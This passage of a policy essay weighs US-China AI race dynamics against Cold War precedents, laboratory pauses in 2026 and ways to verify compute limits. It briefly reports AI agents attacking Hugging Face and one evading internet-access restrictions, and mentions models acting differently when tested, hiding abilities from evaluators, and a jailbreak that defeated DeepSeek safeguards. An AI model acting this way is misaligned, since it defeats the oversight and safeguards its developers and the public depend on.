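Zilinskas thinks two men with other motives did most to bring about the expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to rebuild Soviet biology after Stalin and Khrushchev had spent decades backing Trofim Lysenko's bogus theories. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it from officers who thought it pointless for a country with nuclear weapons. Nixon's decision may have strengthened those officers' case, because one reason the Americans gave for stopping was that biological weapons had little military use. Smirnov could answer them by claiming that the Americans were still working in secret. Moscow therefore had its own race narrative, which was probably used mainly to win support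 for a programme that powerful people already wanted.

### Why only one of these beliefs came close to making itself true

Of the three false beliefs, only the missile gap came close to producing the race it described. The Germans never discovered how much the Americans were doing, so they had nothing to respond to. The Americans likewise had no firm proof of the Soviet biological programme until 1989, and they did not restart their own. But the Soviets could see the American missiles, felt threatened by them and were able to build more of their own. A false belief about a rival can sustain a race only if the rival notices what the believer does.

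Better information also had less effect than one might expect once a project was well under way. News that Germany had no bomb persuaded only one scientist to leave the Manhattan Project, and Kennedy had already committed himself to a missile build-up when the new, lower count of Soviet missiles arrived. By then, both projects had supporters who wanted them for other reasons. The lower count might have had more effect in 1959, before the Air Force and two presidential candidates had staked their reputations on the existence of a missile gap.

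The biological weapons case shows when a rival can take advantage of restraint. Soviet officials expected to cheat without being caught, because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant and the treaty did not provide for inspections. The Soviet programme also had well-placed advocates. American restraint was much harder to verify than Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, so it did little to weaken the claim that the Americans were cheating too.

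It is less clear that the Soviets expanded their programme because the Americans had stopped. They had started it in 1928, when no other country had one, and they wanted to use genetic engineering, which was new. If the Americans had continued, Smirnov would have had an even better argument for expanding it. The United States also seems to have lost little by stopping. It could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet biological weapons could not reach the American mainland beyond Alaska. Their only known victims were Soviet citizens, including at least 66 who died in 1979 when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. A country that gave up superintelligence while its rival built it might lose far more, if superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage.

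### How far AI resembles these cases

Governments paid for the bombs, missiles and biological weapons of earlier arms races and could have stopped the work by cutting the funding, but most of the money for frontier AI comes from private companies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among companies and one between the superpowers, and compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s. He argues for an arms control agreement and expects it to make the companies less ruthless as well. The missile race offers little support for that expectation. An American company that built ICBMs had one customer, the government, which could stop ordering them, whereas AI companies would still be competing for millions of customers after Washington and Beijing reached an agreement.

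A data centre built because of an exaggerated fear of China can still serve paying customers, whereas a Minuteman missile built in response to an imaginary missile gap had no other use. The data centre's owners therefore have less reason to check whether the fear was justified. A rival also has more trouble interpreting a data centre than a missile silo. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons research, where a visitor could mistake a harmless laboratory for a weapons plant, or the reverse.

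Satellites ended the belief in a missile gap because launchers are large and can be counted. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the photographs don't show what the software inside can do. The Bulletin article cites a warning from the engineer Missy Cummings that AI advances are easy to fake and that other countries may spend heavily trying to match them. Khrushchev's bluff shows that this can work. But the article appeared four months before ChatGPT, and companies in both countries have since released models that anyone can test. That makes it harder to bluff about products already on sale, though it is still easy to bluff about unreleased ones.

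The Bulletin article also played down the "AI gap" with China on the grounds that America and its allies led in chips, research and talent. Its warning against panic is still sensible, but DeepSeek would have shocked an official who read the article as a forecast that China would stay well behind.

Rivals in AI can also read much of each other's research, which should make a mistake like Compton's less likely. American physicists began withholding their results around 1940, so German scientists could not learn from the journals that they were wrong about graphite. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals, correctly concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their models, Americans would probably take it as a sign of a secret programme, and they might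 be right.

People can read a rival's publications and still misunderstand them. Soviet officers assumed that an American military journal worked like a Soviet one. Americans may make the opposite mistake if they treat a Chinese company's ambitions as government policy or assume that a document Beijing publishes is mainly propaganda.

The Bulletin article uses cases in which Americans overestimated a threat, but they have also underestimated threats. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in 1953, four years later than it did. Three or four famous cases can't establish which error is more common, especially since a secret that a rival keeps successfully may never become famous.

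The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most troubling precedent for anyone who concludes from public documents that China is not racing to superintelligence. In 1975 a careful reader of Soviet public documents would have learned that the government had condemned biological weapons and signed a treaty against them, but could not have discovered Biopreparat. A secret superintelligence project would be harder to hide because of the chips and electricity it would use. Inlow also reasoned from the resources a secret project would need when he asked where the construction workers were, and he was right. But this reasoning would have failed for a biological programme, and it would become less reliable for AI if a powerful system could be trained with far fewer chips.

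## What one side can change alone

Nobody outside the Chinese government can rule out a secret superintelligence project, so Americans who want to change course alone have to consider how much doing so would harm them if China were racing. Some people who think the harm would be ruinous also worry a great deal about losing control of AI.

### The case for keeping the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case most fully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He assumes that superintelligence would be decisive in war. In 1991, a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He also assumes that China will make an extraordinary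 effort to compete once its leaders understand this, and that a dictatorship with obedient robot police might last forever.

Aschenbrenner argues that developers may have to stop at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control what they are building. A country two years ahead could do this without losing its lead, unlike one only two months ahead. He doesn't expect a treaty to provide the time, because a country could secretly break it and race ahead. In his account, America would offer China a deal once it was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and America would share the benefits and leave China's government alone.

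This argument is better than the usual complaint that regulation helps China, because it includes safety as a reason for staying ahead. It also explains why slowing down too early could be a waste. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

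Amodei also thinks that a Chinese lead would endanger democracies. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his argument that Chinese projects would take the risks American companies are trying to avoid. He adds that even if these projects kept control of their AI, they could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. He therefore wants democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allows.

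Anthropic's target is an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Its paper *2028* (2026) puts the current lead at several months or more and gives some evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the figures are still a reason to worry about a Chinese lead. They are better evidence about misuse than about whether anyone would lose control of a superintelligence.

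### Whether anyone would spend the lead

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the argument for racing combines four claims: AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, it would be good for America to have that advantage, America could get it soon enough to justify the effort, and racing would still be the best policy once rivals reacted. People who argue for racing mostly defend these claims together, but someone could accept the first three and reject the last.

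Aschenbrenner's plan needs a government that races until it is well ahead and then decides to slow down. Officials who have heard for years that China is right behind them are unlikely to recognise when their lead is large enough. American leaders kept building missiles even after they learned in 1961 that they were far ahead of the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

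No single laboratory controls the American lead over China. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei puts the leading American laboratories no more than a few months apart most of the time, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A laboratory that stopped for six months might still be level with China or slightly ahead, but its American competitors would have overtaken it. Aschenbrenner would avoid this by bringing the work into one government-led project, which would leave the decision to government officials.

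A growing American lead might also provoke China to attack, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous", and hopes that the deal he proposes would prevent this. But China would have to accept the deal just before America became strong enough to break it. If the lead is large but not decisive, Mateusz expects something like the Cold War with more dangerous weapons.

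Finally, China could copy American work, as Aschenbrenner and his critics agree. He thought in 2024 that infiltrating American laboratories was trivially easy, and that a spy could pass on the most important algorithms in an hour's phone call. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have kept close partly by training on American models' answers and evading chip controls. If a rival can copy every new model within two months, working faster moves both countries forward and leaves the lead at two months. So even someone who accepts the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument should care more about security than speed.

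These replies are stronger arguments against rushing to extend a lead than against keeping one. If China really were racing and had caught up, America would have no lead to give up by slowing down.

### Words, beliefs and conduct

An American president could stop promising "global dominance" without reducing the number of chips the country has. If China were racing, America would be no less prepared. The drawback would be political, because people who want new chip factories or power lines would lose an argument that persuades both parties, as Grace Werner points out in Palladium.

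The benefit of dropping race language is uncertain too, because there is no good evidence that this language has changed Chinese policy. The habit is also hard to break. Anthropic warns in *2028* that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but in the same paper it writes of "AI dominance" and calls 2026 a "breakaway opportunity" for American AI.

China may also ignore gentler American rhetoric if American conduct stays the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that when Amodei called for slower progress, he also supported restrictions on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

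A government can change its own beliefs by learning more about its rival, which doesn't require the rival's agreement. If China were racing, America would find out sooner. In the earlier stag hunt, a government that thought there was a 40% chance its rival would race would race too, with an expected payoff of 2.6. If it could find out for certain before choosing, its expected payoff would be 3.2. Spying can still go wrong, as it did with the U-2 in 1960, and it may reveal that the rival is equally advanced, which can make both sides more reckless.

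Intelligence agencies would need to estimate separately how good Chinese models are and what Beijing intends to do with them. Anyone can measure a published model's abilities by testing it, but intentions are easier to judge from where the government sends its chips, electricity and best researchers. Agencies would also benefit from writing down in advance what would count as evidence of a race, such as a sudden ban on publishing model weights. Otherwise analysts can fit almost any news to what they already believe. Agencies should keep dissenting estimates too, since the US Army and Navy's unpopular forecasts of Soviet missiles were the closest to the truth.

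Better security is worth having whatever China does, because it protects a lead if China is racing and keeps dangerous models away from criminals if it isn't. Anthropic has moved sensitive training to isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal weaknesses, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). AI can also help defenders. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

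Safety research can be worth funding even if a rival gets the results for free. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants another to lose control of superintelligence, so whoever learns how to control it has a reason to tell everyone. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful to an army, while a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. Accident reports and methods of testing for danger are safer to share.

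Such reports might also reduce the risk that a cautious leader faces. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up, which is what advocates of racing fear most. In the model, a smaller supply of chips doesn't prevent this outcome, but it no longer occurs once the laggard thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. If that is right, convincing Chinese officials that AI is dangerous could protect America better than another round of chip controls. But this is only a model, and chip controls might still limit how far a sprinting laggard could get.

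Stopping all frontier training for a year would be at the expensive end. If China carried on, America might lose its whole lead.

### Osgood's small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood looked for something between doing nothing and giving up a large advantage. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, usually shortened to GRIT, for rivals who distrust each other too much to negotiate. One side begins alone:

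1. It declares that it wants to reduce tension and announces a small step in advance.
2. It takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and makes it easy to check.
3. It invites the rival to respond in whatever way the rival chooses.
4. It keeps enough weapons throughout to deter or resist an attack.
5. If the rival responds, it takes a slightly larger step. If not, it tries a few more small ones before stopping, and it resists any attempt to take advantage.

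Announcing the step makes it harder for the rival to dismiss it as accidental or forced. Osgood wanted to continue taking steps for a while without a response, because a suspicious government would probably see the first step as a trick. Keeping the means of defence limits the damage if the rival really is aggressive, which makes the method much safer than trusting the rival.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory tests of these ideas in 1978. People playing games like the prisoner's dilemma tended to cooperate more with a partner who announced friendly moves and then made them. However, they were playing for small stakes and didn't have to answer to military superiors.

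### Kennedy in 1963

President Kennedy came close to following Osgood's procedure. In a speech on 10 June 1963 he asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

*The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, traces what followed Kennedy's speech. The Soviet newspaper Izvestia printed it in full, and within a week Khrushchev welcomed it and said he was ending production of strategic bombers. At the United Nations, the Soviets dropped their objection to sending observers to Yemen, and the Americans dropped theirs to giving Hungary's delegation full status. In June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.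 Kennedy approved the sale of wheat to the Soviet Union in October. The exchange of gestures had begun to slow before his assassination in November.

Etzioni recognised that neither side gave up much in its first steps. The Americans had recently finished a large series of tests and needed time to study the results, and Khrushchev's bombers were becoming obsolete. He thought the gestures mattered because they changed the mood in both countries and made the treaty politically possible.

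The mood had also changed because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China. Kennedy announced in the same speech that test ban talks would soon begin in Moscow, so the Soviets had agreed to negotiate before he stopped testing. The episode is consistent with Osgood's theory, but one case with this many causes can't prove it.

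Kennedy also took little risk, because the Americans could detect atmospheric tests from far away and could resume their own. When the Soviets ended an earlier voluntary halt in September 1961 with a series of more than 50 explosions in about two months, the United States was testing underground again within two weeks. The 1963 treaty didn't end the arms race, since both countries kept testing underground and building missiles.

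### Gorbachev's unanswered halt

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviets had just completed a burst of tests and that America needed to keep testing to be sure its weapons worked. Gorbachev extended the halt several times and let American scientists put seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The United States conducted more than 20 tests during the halt, and the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987.

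Gorbachev's later steps were much larger. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Western governments made no matching cut at the time, and the new Bush administration spent its first months reviewing whether to trust him. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

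Some reciprocation came later. A 1990 treaty limited tanks and other heavy weapons on both sides. In September 1991 President Bush ordered the withdrawal of most American short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later.

The Soviet Union ceased to exist by the end of 1991, much more because of its economy and restive republics than because of its test halt or troop cuts. Still, officials asked to imitate Gorbachev will notice that he gave up far more than he received.

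### Why a signal has to cost something

The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) why some of these steps were more convincing than others. Copeland had warned that a friendly gesture may be a trick. Kydd argues that a signal is believable if a sincere government would be willing to send it and a deceitful one usually wouldn't.

Suppose American officials think there is a 60% chance that China is racing, and China then makes a gesture that it would certainly make if it weren't. If a racing China would make the same gesture nine times out of ten, the officials should still think there is a 57% chance of a race. If a racing China would make it only one time in four, they should lower their estimate to 27%, which is below the one third at which caution became the better choice in the stag hunt. These figures are invented, but they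 show that a gesture's effect depends heavily on how much a country that was secretly racing would lose by making it.

Soviet tank divisions in East Germany were much more useful for invading Western Europe than for defending Moscow, so a peaceful Soviet Union would give up less by withdrawing them than an aggressive one would. Either kind of government would lose little by halting tests soon after a burst of them. Kydd treats Gorbachev's large concessions as the signals that persuaded the West.

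Measures that also serve a country's own interests are weak evidence of restraint. An America determined to win would also protect its model weights, so better security can't convince China that America isn't racing. Osgood's first steps have a similar weakness, since their small size makes them safe but also unconvincing. A series of them may work better, because a deceiver would have to keep making concessions.

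AI has few obvious equivalents of the tank divisions, since data centres have so many uses. The best candidate may be a limit on the largest training runs. China could offer one without giving up much if it mainly wanted robots in factories, but not if it were racing to build superintelligence. An American limit would signal a greater sacrifice because American companies depend more on such runs, which would also make it harder to get through Congress.

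### The laboratories' pauses of 2026

The American laboratories have tried restraint more recently than the superpowers. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several pauses followed:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training its latest models for release by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
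| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

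*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause came after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

Competitors copied some promises, but there is little sign that they copied the pauses. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI agreed to match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators. A few hours after Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released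 four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents.

There is little sign that the companies lost their position. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic released new models in September and again on 9 November, just before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, although index funds had to buy them that day. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

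The largest claimed loss came from an earlier decision by Anthropic to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, and it flatters his company. A laboratory can also use a model internally before selling it, so holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow the next model.

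Pauses that follow an incident are a weak test of whether a company can restrain itself in a race because, in Kydd's terms, a company that fully intended to race would have paused too. A company whose agents have just broken into another company has to stop and repair them whatever its competitors are doing. Carrying on could also bring lawsuits and new regulation, which may hurt the company more than a short pause would. Competitors have no reason to respond to such a pause, just as other airlines have no reason to fly less when one airline grounds its aircraft after a crash.

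Anthropic's training delay is a better test, since Amodei says no incident caused it. He calls six weeks "very substantial". A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and about 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. If the delay is real, a company has started to use its lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, although on a small scale and without first winning the race.

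Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready. But in October the company had already told investors, in its share sale prospectus, that it was delaying the training run by more than a month. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, so the disclosure is more believable than an essay. Smaller experiments are continuing and will recover some of the lost time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has less choice than outsiders can see.

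In early December 2026 it was too soon to measure how much the delay had hurt Anthropic. Any harm should become visible in 2027, if Anthropic's next model arrives later than its competitors' models or is no better than them. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. Extending it while Google and OpenAI kept releasing better models would be a much harder test than anything the laboratories faced in 2026.

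## Steps that depend on the rival

A laboratory that delays its next model while its competitors carry on bears all the losses from the delay. A conditional commitment, "we will slow down if you do", avoids this in principle. A laboratory that makes this commitment gives up nothing until its rival also slows down, and it can speed up again if the rival cheats. That would remove unilateral loss, the harm a party suffers if it restrains itself and its rival does not. But a laboratory can respond to cheating only after discovering it, so the protection depends on how well inspections detect cheating.

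The stag hunt shows how good they would have to be. In that game, a cautious government got 4 if its rival was cautious and 0 if the rival raced. Suppose it now has a probability d of discovering a racing rival in time to race too, which gives it 2 instead of 0. If q is the chance that the rival races, caution is worth 4(1 − q) + 2dq and racing is still worth 3 − q, so caution is better when q is below 1/(3 − 2d). The table gives this threshold and the equivalent ones for a government that dreads coming second.

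| Value of coming second | Never discovers cheating | Discovers half of it | Discovers 90% | Discovers 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| −4 | 14% | 25% | 63% | 94% |
| −97 | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

With good inspections, a government can reasonably be cautious even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. But if it believes that coming second would be ruinous, even inspections that catch nine cheats in ten may not be enough. The people who believe the most dramatic race narrative are therefore the hardest to reassure.

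A conditional promise can also work in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing was better whatever the rival did. In that game, cheating on a cautious rival was worth 5 and joint caution was worth 4. If the rival discovers the cheating with probability d and starts racing, cheating is worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, which is less than 4 once d is above one third. Inspections would change nothing without the threat to respond.

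### Agreeing what to limit

"Slow down" is too vague for anyone to check compliance. Amodei wants democracies to slow down only by as much as they lead China, so both governments would first have to agree on the size of the lead. Bauschard asks what kind of lead counts. America might have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI in its factories, and a lead on a test can disappear when the next model comes out.

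The amount of computing used to train a model is easier to define. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. Neither law sets a ceiling, but a treaty could set one in the same unit. An H200 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, about 29,000 chips would take 100 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could have done about 20 such runs at once. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would not affect universities or most businesses.

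The limit would also go out of date quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, roughly 3,600 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. The limit would also have to cover reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the improvement in new models.

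Two governments can interpret even a clear number differently. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared what American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries said about DeepSeek. American officials took the company's use of Nvidia's weakened chips as evidence that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Xinhua's website presented it as evidence that the blockade had failed. Engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu were less triumphant and pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. If the two governments could draw opposite lessons from the same chips, they would need to agree in advance on what an inspector's findings would mean.

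### What inspectors could find out

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether a country has enough for a large training run | Smuggled chips, chips China makes itself, and what any chip is doing | Manufacturers have records, but there is no shared register |
| Watching and inspecting data centres | Size, cooling and power use from outside, and the number of chips from inside | The software, and work spread over many ordinary sites | Satellites already watch them, but the two countries have no inspection agreement |
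| Monitoring training runs | How large a run is, and whether the developer described it truthfully | Runs on chips that nobody registered | Mostly research designs |
| Outside evaluators | What a model can do, and how its developer handles problems | Models nobody shows them, and abilities a model conceals | Some work with American laboratories, but there is no known exchange with China |

Smuggling makes it much harder to count China's AI chips, even though a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of Nvidia's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range runs from too few chips for the training run in the example above to enough for several. American records also leave out Huawei's chips, which matter more as China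 replaces foreign suppliers.

Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more than satellites can, and rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, checking what left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Both teams could recognise a missile by its size, but an inspector who needs to know what a data centre is computing may have to see a company's most valuable secrets.

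Yonadav Shavit proposed a way round this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code that doesn't reveal the weights. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would later check the fingerprints from a sample of chips against the record, and repeat short stretches of training to make sure the record was true.

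Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a secret run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling registered chips can't detect a run on unregistered ones, so this method depends on an accurate count of all chips. Chinese officials would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

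Outside evaluation is the most developed of these checks. Evaluators can test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that counting chips can't reveal. Those who work inside a laboratory can also see models before release and may notice when managers ignore a warning. But evaluators can't rule out an undisclosed second laboratory, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

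Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually verify agreements by combining six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They also found that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or needed much tougher testing. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI itself might help by monitoring arms control agreements. A machine that both sides trusted could examine a rival's secrets and report only whether the rival had kept the agreement, but such a machine is hard to build when the two governments don't trust each other's chips.

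An agreement also needs a response to cheating that is severe enough to deter it but doesn't end the agreement over a mistake. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States complained for six years without leaving the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviets admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could wait because the radar was years from completion. A 100-day AI training run could finish before diplomats had agreed on what the inspectors had seen, so the two sides would have to decide beforehand which discoveries would allow the other side to resume work, and how much work.

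### Amodei's offer and Washington's answer

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

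Admitting evaluators was the easiest of the three steps for a laboratory to take alone, because it can do so and still race. Coordinating the pace is much harder because it depends on what competitors do. American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, may also be an obstacle. If the laboratories did agree to slow down, the evaluators already inside each of them could check whether they had.

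The answers from Washington came within days and all mentioned China. On 13 September, President Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said he wanted to keep leading China (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails but called losing America's edge a "national security threat". Two days later, he said that a moratorium would give up the lead and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they built but thought it important to stay ahead (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

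The three men were mostly answering a proposal that Amodei hadn't made. Johnson objected to a moratorium, but Amodei wanted a limited slowdown and had quoted Bessent approvingly on the danger of falling behind. None of the three said in these remarks what America should do if China also agreed to slow down. Amodei had left them room to avoid the question by telling CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused.

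Along with this restraint, Amodei called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese laboratories that train on American models' answers. These measures are consistent with restraint because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown, and a country with fewer chips has fewer places to hide a large training run.

But the combination makes a poor conditional commitment. "We will slow down if you do" offers China something in return for restraint. As China could reasonably understand Amodei's plan, America can slow down while China is behind, and will try to keep it there. If China caught up, the American slowdown would end even if China had been careful. The controls may also make an agreement harder to verify, because they encourage China to make its own chips, which outsiders can't easily count. Katzke and Futerman's warning that a growing lead could provoke an attack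 applies here too, and a 2025 FP Analytics report cited by Bauschard named Taiwan as a possible target.

### How Chinese commentators read it

In a short public answer on 14 September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo called for open and inclusive development but, in the remarks Xinhua reported, neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

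State and party media were more hostile, and had been before the essay. In June People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American companies and politicians of "fabricating false narratives" about Chinese AI. In September the Global Times argued that Washington's refusal to slow down and Amodei's proposal were both meant to contain China. It based this partly on Amodei's request for tighter controls. It also cited Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, to suggest that Americans wanted a slowdown because they were losing their lead.

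The experts in the newspaper's articles made different complaints. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expected no company to slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, worried that Washington's preoccupation with China was pushing safety aside. He objected to rules that would lock in one country's advantage, so he might accept rules that wouldn't.

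Ma's prediction was partly wrong, since Anthropic announced a delay to its main training run in November. His suspicion was still reasonable in September, when nobody had slowed down except after an incident. But these interviews are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. The Global Times chose whom to quote, wrote for foreign readers, and mostly asked specialists in trade and foreign policy. China also has fewer advanced chips than America, so it suits China to say that nobody should use AI rules to preserve a lead, just as Amodei's plan suits Anthropic.

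Chinese scientists who work on AI's dangers have gone further than the government. In July 2025 Andrew Yao, one of China's most distinguished computer scientists, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers in Shanghai in calling for verifiable international "red lines" for AI. Chinese foreign policy specialists tend to be less ambitious. A Tsinghua University scholar called a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic and recommended that the two countries exchange methods for testing models, rehearse emergencies, and agree on terminology.

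### One dialogue with two names

The two governments had already tried talks on AI under President Biden. They met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

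Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. Officials held the first session in September during trade talks, according to a Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump did not expect much from it. Just before Xi's visit to Washington, he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

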